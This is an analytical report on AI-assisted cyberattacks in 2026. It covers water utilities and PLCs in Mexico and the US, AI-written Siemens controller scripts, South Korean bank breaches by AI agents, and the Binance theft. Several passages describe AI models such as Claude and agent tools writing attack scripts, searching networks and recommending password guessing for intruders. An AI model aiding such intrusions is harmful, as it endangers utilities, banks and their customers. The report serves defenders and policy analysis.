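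The second conclusion is that defenders have less time. Claude wrote tools in hours that would ordinarily have taken days or weeks, and found the gateway much sooner than Dragos would expect of a person working by hand. Dragos's judgement isn't based on a controlled comparison, but its staff investigate such intrusions for a living, and it is hard to dispute that Claude sped up the work.

The effect of the lost time depends on how defenders find intruders. Suppose a utility has a 5% chance each day of noticing someone in its office network. It then has a 66% chance of noticing an intruder before they find the gateway if the search takes three weeks, and a 5% chance if it takes one day. A hurried intruder is easier to notice, so the true daily chance would be higher, but it would have to rise to about 66% to cancel the advantage of speed.

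AI saves time mainly on the search, though. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, much of the work came after the attackers had found a way to the control systems, when they had to learn how each one worked. Finding a gateway in an afternoon does not shorten that work unless AI can also study the systems.

Dragos infers from the shorter warning time that firewalls, patches and good passwords are still necessary but no longer enough, and that companies must also be able to detect an intruder inside the control network. Dragos has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells monitoring for control networks, but the advice is sound. It would have been worth following at the smaller Polish heat plant, where the intruders explored the network unnoticed for a week.

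### Why one failed login says little

The one failed AI attack on Monterrey's water utility is weak evidence that basic security can stop such attacks. A method that succeeds 19 times in 20 still fails once in 20, so a single failure shows little about the method's general success rate.

The result is also specific to this utility, which Gambit described as better kept than most of the other victims. Some other sites are less secure. At the Polish heat plant, for example, the PLC still had its factory password, and Claude's lists included factory passwords. If, for illustration, one utility in 10 had a gateway with a password on such a list, an attacker who tried 10 utilities would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. Each further attempt would take little work, since the research into the supplier's documentation would carry over to every utility with the same product. Later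 in the year, other attackers reached controllers that had no gateway or other boundary in front of them.

The attacker also made little effort, and Kaspersky ICS CERT calls the attempt "tentative and unsuccessful". The attacker wanted data, had other victims to steal from, and made two rounds of password guesses after learning of the gateway only that day or shortly before. A group that wanted to shut off the water would probably have searched an engineer's computer for the password, waited for someone to type it, or attacked the supplier.

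However, the utility also withstood the attacker's repeated and varied attempts to spread through its office network, and this second obstacle is better evidence than the failed password guesses. Claude had the full survey and recommended guessing the password, so it had apparently not found a better way through.

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects the gap to close because industrial companies are increasingly bringing their OT problems to public models, which accumulate knowledge that attackers will one day exploit. That mechanism is speculative because it depends on whether providers train on what those customers type. Even if they don't, better general models trained on published manuals could close the gap.

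Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tracked a possibly related campaign between April and June 2026 whose targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The operators ran their own chat interface to several AI models and seem to have used it to repair scripts that kept failing. The researchers found the interface because it had been left open to the internet. The security company CloudSEK sees overlaps with the campaign Gambit described, but nobody has established that the same person was behind both. Unit 42 describes attempts to steal data but no attempt on a control system.

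Ordinary criminals seldom cross the boundary even when they are well established in the office network. Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* found no case that quarter in which a ransomware group directly manipulated a control system. Many ransomware groups now only steal data and threaten to publish it, so they have little reason to learn how pumps are controlled. Some victims still lost production that quarter, because the attackers had encrypted office or server systems that the plant relied on, or because the owner shut those systems down as a precaution. An intruder who never gets past the gateway could therefore still cause an outage at a utility, and a strong gateway password would not prevent it.

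## The attacks on internet-exposed industrial controllers, summer 2026

The Monterrey attacker got no further than a login page, but in the summer of 2026 attackers reached controllers at US water utilities that had no gateway or firewall in front of them. In the same weeks a small British power plant reportedly shut down after a cyberattack, and in August US agencies warned that someone was using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers. The evidence for each of the three summer events is separate, and only the Siemens case includes documented use of AI, though press accounts often combine them into a single story of AI-assisted Iranian sabotage.

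### The warnings about Iranian-affiliated hackers

On 7 April 2026, a few weeks into the war between the United States and Iran, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies reported that since at least March a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted programmable logic controllers at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The controllers were exposed to the internet and badly configured, so the attackers could connect to them with the programming software that manufacturers supply to engineers. The attackers altered project files, which hold a controller's program, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. The attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses for a few victims.

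The agencies had reported similar attacks before. In a campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a hacker group tied to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices.

An update on 22 July 2026 described a more skilful attack. At one victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that a system could become unsafe without warning its operators. Altering the safety instructions while leaving the rest working requires an understanding of the program, which the attackers could study because they had copied the files first. The agencies reported no accident as a result.

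Their account of how the attackers got in and what they changed does not mention AI. A model could have helped someone read an unfamiliar controller program, but there is no public evidence that one did.

### Minnesota and the other water systems

On 26 and 27 July, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's water plant went offline for a time, that Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and that Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the state's IT agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found signs of malicious activity there, so the total is not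 a count of towns that lost water.

On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, reported incidents in at least seven states. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes a simple method in which the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Utilities could then no longer monitor their equipment, and in some cases could not run it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered controller programs at several of its sites.

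The most serious known case was in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where the attackers locked operators out and shut down a pump station. Water pressure fell, so the utility advised its nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes the advisory as brief.

In August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity in July against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector. The statement, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, adds that the way in was commonly a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA counted the systems targeted and has not published how many of them lost control of anything. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that at least 12 states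 were affected and that, in CISA's view, none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used public coverage and counted fewer attacks. Its state totals, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated the Georgia attack as medium in severity and all the others as low or medium-low.

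An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers chose Minnesota for political reasons, because President Trump was already feuding with the state's Democratic government in an election year. But the FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by outside contractors, so the attackers could instead have found one weak installation and then found the contractor's other customers in the same way. Minnesota may also have looked harder for signs of the attack than other states did.

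No government agency has formally said who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies were confident it was the Revolutionary Guard but were still debating which group within it, and that Trump had said he did not think Iran was the culprit. CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, but this is weak evidence because Iranian groups exaggerate what they have done, as CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* points out. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports that investigators also considered whether someone had posed as Iranian. In November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still described Iran's link to the attacks as suspected.

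The role of AI is unknown. The alerts that the FBI, EPA and CISA issued on 30 July do not mention it. The attackers did not need AI, because changing an address and setting a password takes the same few actions at every site, and an ordinary script can repeat them.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued joint advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It reports that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers looked for exposed or poorly protected devices, connected to them with scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, and read and sometimes changed data in the devices' memory. The most frequently targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

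According to the agencies, AI reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed. The scripts draw on known weaknesses and public information about the controllers, and AI lets people who know far less about industrial equipment turn that information into working tools far faster. The attackers can also revise a script quickly when it fails or when a defender blocks it. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks similarly says in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that attackers might once have had to obtain the device or study its technical manuals before they could target it.

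This affects the operational-capacity barrier as well as the context-knowledge barrier. If a model can produce a working script for each maker's controllers in an afternoon, the variety of equipment gives less protection than it did. Attackers may also be able to test their methods on exposed controllers in other people's plants instead of buying equipment. The agencies say that these attackers were refining their methods against particular Siemens models.

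An attacker can use a script to read a controller's memory and still not know how the plant works. A number in memory may be a tank level, a pump speed or a temperature, and an attacker who changes it without knowing which it is cannot predict the result. The agencies think the attackers were reading data to understand the sites and prepare to disrupt them later.

The agencies have not confirmed any sabotage. They judge that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" and capability development in preparation for operational effects. They report that the attackers wrote data to controllers, and describe this as possible testing or preparation. They list equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences of such access.

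AI use is therefore documented in these attacks, but at the lowest of the four levels. The advisory describes AI writing code and does not mention an agent choosing targets or running an intrusion. It also does not explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-written, whereas CERT Polska gave its reasons for a similar judgement about the wiper in Poland.

### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Its report is the only source for most of the story, including the length of the shutdown and the link to Iran. According to Ynet's summary, the most detailed one, staff spent the four days restoring the plant, and the Telegraph believed that no earlier cyberattack had stopped a British power station.

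The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a small-scale generator, and said that there had been no threat to the wider grid and that "nobody lost power". Envirotec (2026) reports that he called the generator "tiny" compared with what most people would think of as a power station, and that the government has not publicly attributed the attack to Iran. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards. The National (2026) reports that suspicion fell on CyberAv3ngers.

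The government has not named the plant, and nobody has published what kind of plant it was or how the attackers got in. According to the Irish Times (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, apparently had no reports of outages from regulated operators of power stations. This is compatible with the Telegraph's report, because a government source told the Telegraph that the site was "nowhere near" the size at which a generator must by law notify the authorities of a cyberattack. Its owner would not have counted as a regulated operator, but could have reported the attack voluntarily.

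The Telegraph suggested that the attack might have been a demonstration of the hackers' abilities. This is speculation, as is any role for AI. Ynet mentions AI only in connection with a general government risk assessment from July, which warned that automation could make attacks on infrastructure faster and more accessible.

### How separate events became one story

The Axios article is an example of this merging. Under a headline about AI "supercharging" hacks of utilities, it covers the British plant, the American water systems and the Siemens scripts within a few lines. It says the AI-written script targeted a kind of device that had played a key role in the water attacks, which is true of PLCs in general. But as of 30 July, the FBI had seen the July attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, while the advisory on AI concerned Siemens.

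By the July update, the Iranian-affiliated group in the April warning had also targeted Siemens controllers, so it could be behind the AI-written scripts. Mueller told Axios he had medium confidence that one group carried out both the American and the British attacks. He also acknowledged that nobody had said which devices the hackers accessed in Britain, and without that information the case for a link rests largely on timing.

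| Event | Confirmed effect | Who did it | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US controllers since March 2026 | Disruption and financial loss at a few organisations | Iranian-affiliated group, according to US agencies | Unknown |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Loss of control, some loss of pressure and flooding | Suspected Iranian, no formal attribution | Unknown |
| Siemens controllers, advisory of August 2026 | None; preparation only | Not named | Documented, for writing scripts |
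| British power plant, July 2026 | A small generator affected; four-day shutdown reported by the Telegraph | Suspected Iranian, no official attribution | Unknown |

### Why the damage stayed small

The attacks on the water systems needed very few steps because there was no access barrier. At a 95% success rate per step, a three-step attack succeeds about 86% of the time, and a 20-step intrusion about 36%. The attackers also had little chance of being detected beforehand, because they did not spend weeks inside an office network. They did not have to understand the site either, since locking the owner out of a pump controller requires no knowledge of what the pump supplies.

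The attack's simplicity also limited its effects. Changing a controller's address cut the utility off from it but probably cut off the attackers too, so they could not go on to adjust the process or interfere with the repair. The FBI and EPA found that the impact varied with the equipment and with whether the controller ran something or only monitored it. In Clayton County, the attackers disabled a controller that was important to a large system, though they may not have known that beforehand.

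Water systems can also tolerate some disruption. Braham's tower usually holds about two days' supply, so the town could lose its well pump without any resident losing water. Workers there noticed the fault before any alarm reached them, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News. In South St. Paul, employees kept the service going by running the equipment by hand. CISA (2026) reported that other utilities needed "sustained" manual operation, which is a heavy burden on a small staff.

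CSIS credits manual operation and reserve supplies with preventing severe effects "such as flooding or contamination". This slightly overstates their success, because the FBI had received reports of flooding, but the FBI and EPA also found that a victim's ability to switch to manual operation helped determine how badly it was affected.

The small size of the sites also limited the damage. The United States has more than 150,000 separate water systems, mostly with their own pipes and pumps, so a failure in one town does not spread to the next. By CISA's count, the attackers targeted roughly one system in 1,500. Power plants share a grid, but the British generator was too small for its loss to matter to the grid, and a large blackout would require the loss of a great many plants that size at once. The generator was offline for four days, which shows that recovery is not always quick.

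Some equipment has no reserve to draw on during an attack. NDTV reports that later in the year attackers heated hundreds of supermarket refrigerators in Europe to as much as 49°C. A technician can reset a refrigerator as easily as a pump controller, but by then the food has spoiled.

The attacks are harder to interpret because the attackers' intentions are unclear. Small Wars Journal suggests that Iran may have been sending a warning without using its full ability, or that the attacks may have been close to the limit of what it could do. CSIS offers a third reading, in which the attackers hit whatever was easiest and relied on news coverage to magnify the effect. If the same group altered the safety logic that the agencies described on 22 July, that is evidence that it could do more than lock operators out. Someone able to rewrite a controller's safety instructions could have attempted worse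 at some of the July sites. In that case, restraint may be part of the reason the damage was small, along with water towers and manual valves.

### Why small operators were exposed

Small utilities put their controllers on the internet to save labour. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains that a remote connection lets one employee watch a distant pump, receive an alarm after hours, or have a supplier diagnose a fault without a visit. Large power companies meet the same needs through a guarded gateway and have staff to maintain it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that at many of the utilities attacked in July, the controller's modem was connected directly to the internet.

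Some owners may not have known that their controllers were exposed to the internet. CISA warned that operators, suppliers and contractors had installed cellular modems that do not appear in a utility's records or routine security scans. It also said the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes, and Clayton County's utility is not small. Larger operators have more barriers, but attackers can bypass them through a single forgotten modem.

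Gus Serino, a control-systems consultant and former water engineer, told the Inquirer that fixing these systems takes little effort and expense and would remove "most of the low-hanging fruit". Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, escaped most of the trouble because its utilities director had refused repeated advice to connect the control system to the outside world. But a town of 300 people may have nobody whose job includes securing its control system. Chris Harris, who runs the Arkansas Rural Water Association, said operators in such places ask why Iran would care about them, not realising that the attackers hit whatever they can reach.

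The federal government did try to make utilities check their cybersecurity. After a ransomware attack in 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, one of the country's largest fuel pipelines, the Biden administration imposed security rules on pipelines and then on railways. In March 2023 the EPA told states that existing regulations required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of a water utility's OT during sanitary surveys, the periodic inspections of public water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its authority, had skipped public comment and was burdening small towns. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement on 12 July 2023. That October the EPA cancelled it in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) and encouraged states to carry out the reviews voluntarily.

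The water industry had joined the lawsuit. AWWA and NRWA (2023), the associations of water utilities and of rural water systems, argued that states lacked the staff and procedures to carry out the reviews, so utilities risked violations they could not prepare for. They also feared that attackers could learn a utility's weaknesses from the survey reports. This concern had some merit, because a public list of badly protected utilities would help an attacker. But the July attackers did not need one, since anyone can search the internet for exposed controllers.

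A utility in western Arkansas, one of the states that sued, was among the victims in July 2026. Some experts told the Inquirer that the EPA rule might have protected it or similar utilities. This is plausible, because an inspector who asked about remote access would probably have found some of the modems. But the rule only required an assessment, and a town without money could have completed one and still left its controller exposed.

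Indiana, Maryland and New York have recent state laws that require water systems to assess their cyber risks, and authorities knew of no attacks in those states. This is only weak evidence that the laws prevented attacks, because if the attackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, all three would have escaped about 43% of the time.

Opinion in the industry has shifted since the attacks. Kevin Morley of AWWA, which helped defeat the 2023 requirement, now says utilities need minimum standards. He still objects that the earlier version was imposed from above, with no real involvement from the industry. His association supports a bill to create an independent body that would write the standards under EPA oversight. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed giving the EPA explicit authority to require assessments and repairs. The pipeline rules offer some support for Morley's approach. Operators rejected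 the first draft as too prescriptive, the government revised it with their help, and the Trump administration has kept the result.

Standards would still need funding and staff. By August 2026 the administration had cut cybersecurity specialists at the Department of Homeland Security and had not sought to renew the grants that helped states pay for cybersecurity. After the July attacks, Harris's association urged its members in Arkansas to take exposed controllers offline, but he does not know how many did.

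## The South Korean bank breaches and the Binance theft, October 2026

Banks spend far more on security than small water utilities do, and the systems that record their customers' money are not directly connected to the internet. In late September and early October 2026, attackers used AI agents to take personal data from South Korean lenders, but nobody has reported that they moved money out of the banks. At the end of October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after months of preparation that depended mainly on deceiving its staff.

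### Seven lenders in a week

On 1 October Shinhan Bank disclosed that an intruder had got past the identity check on a mobile service for loan brokers and taken the data of about 25,000 customers. The next day KB Kookmin Bank reported a break-in to its employees' mobile work system, and Hana Bank reported one to its sales-support system. Both banks said these systems were separate from internet and mobile banking, according to The Korea Times' *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). By 4 October BNK Busan Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and the consumer lender Hyundai Capital had also reported leaks.

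Seoul Shinmun's *'중국 AI' 손에 쥔 해커…벌써 7개 금융 털렸다* adds the published figures up to 67,565 people, about 40,000 of them Yegaram customers. The total also includes 2,200 records about corporate customers, 146 loan agents and 11 contract developers. KB Kookmin accounted for 119, a figure it later raised to 2,210.

The attackers took names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits and, in some cases, national identity numbers. They did not reach transaction data or any core banking system, meaning the ledger of balances and the software that processes payments, but they do not seem to have tried. According to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, they repeatedly probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents instead of attacking the core networks directly. The breaches therefore provide little evidence of how well the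 core systems would have withstood an attack.

By 3 November the authorities had received reports of 40 incidents at 37 financial companies, in which attackers took more than 473,000 records and stole at least 1 billion won (about $740,000), according to The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026). None of the money came from a bank; Báo Mới's *Hàn Quốc xây dựng mô hình 'AI chống AI'*, a Vietnamese report, places the thefts at electronic payment firms, online investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges* describes a surge of data breaches across many industries later in the autumn, which also hit Korea Electric Power Corp., the state electricity company.

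### What the AI did

At first investigators had only indirect evidence of AI use. They found traces of ARTEX on a server they thought the attacker had used. Anyone could download the tool, so the traces did not identify a person or a country.

Seoul Shinmun reports that the authorities linked at least six attacks to one attacker through shared internet addresses and similar methods. Four were the break-ins at Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan, and the other two were attempts that Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank blocked. The break-ins at Yegaram, Welcome and Hyundai Capital came from different addresses. However, the Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports the same address at all seven breached firms. If Seoul Shinmun's more detailed account is right, a different attacker may have caused the largest leak.

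The security company CrowdStrike published stronger evidence on 7 October, from folders the attacker had left unprotected on the internet. They contained ARTEX settings and records of AI sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, running mainly on a DeepSeek model, to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The attacker also ran separate sessions in Claude Code and asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade stolen Korean data. Some of those sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which Claude Code can use in place of Anthropic's own models, so the headlines about "Claude" do not establish how much Anthropic's models contributed.

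Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the attacker left too many traces to be highly skilled and probably could not have worked on this scale alone without AI. He considered the techniques old and thought AI added speed and volume (Seoul Shinmun, *AI 공격 자동화… 보안 사각 ‘섀도 IT’ 노려*, 2026). The break-ins therefore belong at or near the third of the four levels of AI involvement. A person wrote the instructions and looked for buyers, while the agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them. Nobody has published how often the person stepped in.

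The attacker's identity is still uncertain. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. One session contained a request for a security researcher's résumé that gave a birth date implying an age of 19, and later gave the age as 26. According to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), police had traced 28 internet addresses by 8 October, most of them used to hide the attacker's real location, and did not know whether the attacker was one person or a group.

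### How long the banks took to notice

The Korean bank breaches are a rare case in this field with published detection times. Shinhan took 15 hours 26 minutes to detect its breach, Hana 41 hours 44 minutes and KB Kookmin 67 hours 41 minutes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

Automated attackers need much less time. The FBI found that some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours. In November, attackers took the data of 86,433 customers from Korea Investment Savings Bank's mobile website in under five hours, and two days later they took 178 more records in 19 minutes. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Güney Kore'de bankaya siber saldırı* reports these times from the bank's notice. At the pace of the first theft, copying Shinhan's 25,000 records would take about an hour and a half, a tenth of the time Shinhan took to notice its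 breach.

Copying data was already fast when people did it. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. AI mainly shortens the search for a way in. The journalist 정 reports in *중국산 '무료 AI'에 뚫린 금융권…"보안은 비용 인식부터 바꿔야* that the South Korean security company Everspin used ARTEX to break into a demonstration site resembling a bank's in 22 seconds, for less than a dollar. Everspin built the site itself and sells protection against such attacks, so the test shows how quickly an agent can exploit a weakness that is certain to be there, but not how many banks have one.

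The three detection times average about 42 hours. If a bank has a constant chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, and takes 42 hours on average, it will notice a three-hour data theft in progress about 7% of the time and a week-long attack on its core systems about 98% of the time. Real intruders fit this model less neatly, because a patient one makes less noise than an agent trying every way in, and so is less likely to be detected in any given hour. The three times also come only from break-ins that succeeded. Woori and NH NongHyup stopped theirs, and including their detection times, if they were published, would lower the average.

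A bank can also detect an intruder without knowing what the intruder did. KB Kookmin first reported 119 victims, but the true number was more than 18 times larger.

KB Kookmin had the slowest detection time, although its security budget for the year, 86.1 billion won, was about twice Shinhan's. But KB Kookmin expected to spend only 60% of that budget, and just 17 of its 1,673 IT employees, about 1%, were dedicated security specialists, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). At Shinhan, specialists were 6% of the IT staff. Staffing one post around the clock takes four or five people working ordinary hours, so 17 specialists could cover about four posts if they did nothing else. Two banks are too few to show that staffing made the difference.

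Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found more basic deficiencies at 130, including missing software updates and no security monitoring at night, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026).

The industry had also been warned. On 17 September the Financial Security Institute, which supports the industry's defences, told about 160 people, including staff of KB Kookmin, Hana, Hyundai Capital and Welcome, about an earlier attack on a Korean financial firm. An agent running on a DeepSeek model had found a weakness and installed malware within a day. It had explored as far as the internal servers when the firm cut it off, just before it could download more malware. The Seoul Shinmun reporter 김 (2026), in *‘AI 해킹’ 2주 전 대응책까지 알려줬는데도… 뻥 뚫린 금융권*, notes that the September intruder exploited an outside supplier's unpatched product,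 while the later attacker targeted systems that the banks ran themselves.

After Shinhan found its breach, other firms could detect attacks more easily. The regulators sent the attacker's addresses to about 500 firms and ordered them to check their systems, and Welcome found its leak in an internal review that weekend. The online shops in the Cairn campaign had no such arrangement. The addresses helped only partly, because an attacker can change them, and the security company SK Shieldus warned that an agent can imitate the normal pattern of requests to a service.

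### The controls on moving money

To steal money, a thief has to get past several controls that do not protect customer records. The payment order has to come from the core system, or from someone the core system recognises as the customer. For large payments, dual approval requires a second employee to confirm the order from a separate account, so one stolen password is not enough. Transaction limits cap how much can leave in one payment or one day. Under a hypothetical limit of $50 million a day, stealing $6.3 billion would take more than four months.

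Fraud monitoring compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and holds unusual ones. South Korea's main financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), planned to add a shared index in November, in which an AI model rates suspicious transactions from 0 to 100 to help banks decide whether to freeze them. HeadTopics' *금융위, AI 기반 보안체계 혁신 발표…망분리 규제 전면 해제 추진* describes the plan.

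The remaining controls work after the payment. Banks reconcile their ledgers with the records of the central bank and other banks, usually every day, and a false entry shows up as a mismatch. If staff find it soon enough, the receiving bank can often freeze the money before the thief withdraws it, and the order can be reversed.

Limits keep the loss small until reconciliation reveals it, which happens whether or not the security team saw the intruder. A detection time of 67 hours therefore matters less for money than for personal data, which nobody can reconcile or recall.

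Criminals usually get around the controls by posing as a customer. 정 reported in October that the security industry thought direct losses from the breaches unlikely because transfers and loans in South Korea need a second and third form of authentication. But a gang that Seoul police broke up in 2025 had got past such checks. It hacked six poorly protected websites, took the personal information of 258 wealthy people, and opened 118 mobile phone lines in the names of 89 of them, which it could use to confirm the victims' identities. It then stole 39 billion won from 16 people, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea busts hackers in multi-million crypto heist*. An attempt to take 8.4 billion won of shares from the singer Jungkook failed because a financial institution flagged the transaction as unusual.

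The gang stole about 39 times as much as the attackers took directly in the first five weeks of the 2026 wave, and it started with the same kind of data. Only 16 of the 258 people (6%) lost money, and the operation lasted nearly two years and needed at least 16 people to carry it out. AI agents could collect the data faster, but they would not by themselves have got the phone lines opened. In late November the authorities agreed to activate services that block new accounts and transfers for affected customers, and urged banks to use one-time passwords more widely, according to UPI's *South Korea moves to prevent financial fraud after cyberattacks*.

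These controls do little against an attacker who only wants to stop payments, because dual approval and limits apply to orders being processed, and a wiped server processes none. A bank facing that threat depends on its backup sites and on keeping the attacker out of its core systems.

### Network separation

South Korea introduced an unusually strict network separation rule after a cyberattack in 2013 paralysed the computers of several banks and broadcasters. Financial firms must physically separate internet-connected business networks from the internal systems that handle customer and transaction data, according to The Korea Herald's *FSC chief vows swift plan to ease network separation rules*.

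Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, credits network separation with preventing intrusions from spreading to critical systems. The events of October fit his view but do not confirm it, because the attackers apparently never tried to cross into those systems, and there were no comparable banks without separation. In the case from the September seminar, an agent reached the firm's internal servers before detection stopped it. It is unclear whether those servers were on the protected side.

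The rule could not have prevented the leaks. Loan brokers need to check applications from their phones, so the bank has to put some of the applicant's data where a phone can reach it. A stronger identity check, or a service that returned fewer records, would have helped. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the authorities blamed weak authentication, excessive data retention and excessive access to data.

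On 5 November the FSC announced that it would phase the rule out, starting with the firms best able to defend themselves, and would draw up a plan by the first quarter of 2027. Its reason is that separation also keeps defenders from using cloud services and the most capable AI models. Since June it had allowed selected firms to connect such models for security work. Shinhan and Hana were among them, but this probably did not cause their breaches, since attackers got into KB Kookmin in a similar way and it was not one of the selected firms.

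The detection times support the regulator's view that banks need faster monitoring. They are a weaker argument for ending separation, since a bank can monitor its broker service around the clock with any AI model without connecting its ledger to anything. Hwang recommends matching the degree of separation to a system's importance, which would allow such monitoring. He told The Korea Times that each new link to an outside system gives hackers another possible way in.

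### The Binance theft

Most public information about the Binance breach comes from the company's own initial report. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the sequence of events. In June an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold and send its cryptocurrency, tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who his colleagues were.

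In September they approached a second engineer through a legitimate job site. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* describes two rounds of interviews, one of them a live video call with a supposed personnel officer who shared a social media account full of personal photographs. Near the end, the "chief executive" of a fictitious company asked the engineer to download a test assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise and that erased evidence of its activity.

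On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. One of these engineers had permission to install software on the company's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to install a program that reached the system that signs transfers, and the program authorised payments to them. The theft lasted about four hours and averaged roughly $26 million a minute.

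The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) calls the Binance theft the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, more than four times the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

The Binance theft was not an autonomous attack, because people chose the engineers, ran the interviews and waited for months. The only AI system known to have played a part belonged to the victim. It is unknown whether the attackers also used AI to write malware or prepare the interviews. They stole about 8,500 times as much as the attackers in South Korea had directly stolen by early November.

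| Control | In a bank | At Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Separated core systems | The ledger and payment systems are on a protected network | Attackers crossed from staff computers to the signing system |
| Dual approval | A second employee confirms large payments | The attackers' program obtained valid authorisation, and no second person stopped it |
| Transaction limits | Caps per payment and per day | About $6.3 billion left in four hours |
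| Fraud monitoring | Unusual payments wait for a check | Did not stop the theft in time |
| Reconciliation | Finds false entries, often within a day | Can reveal a loss but not cancel it |
| Reversibility | Banks can often freeze or return the money | $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |

Binance may well have had several of these controls. An intruder who can install software on the machines that enforce a limit or an approval can switch it off or satisfy it. The same would be true in a bank, but a bank's payments also pass through other institutions, which keep their own records and can refuse or hold an order. Cryptocurrency transfers don't pass through such institutions. The network accepts any transfer with a correct signature, and nobody can cancel a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

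Of the $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion (about 45%) was recovered. Stolen coins often pass through companies that can freeze them. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said that traditional finance could not have matched the speed of this coordination. That may be true, but a bank would not normally have let $6.3 billion leave before the response began.

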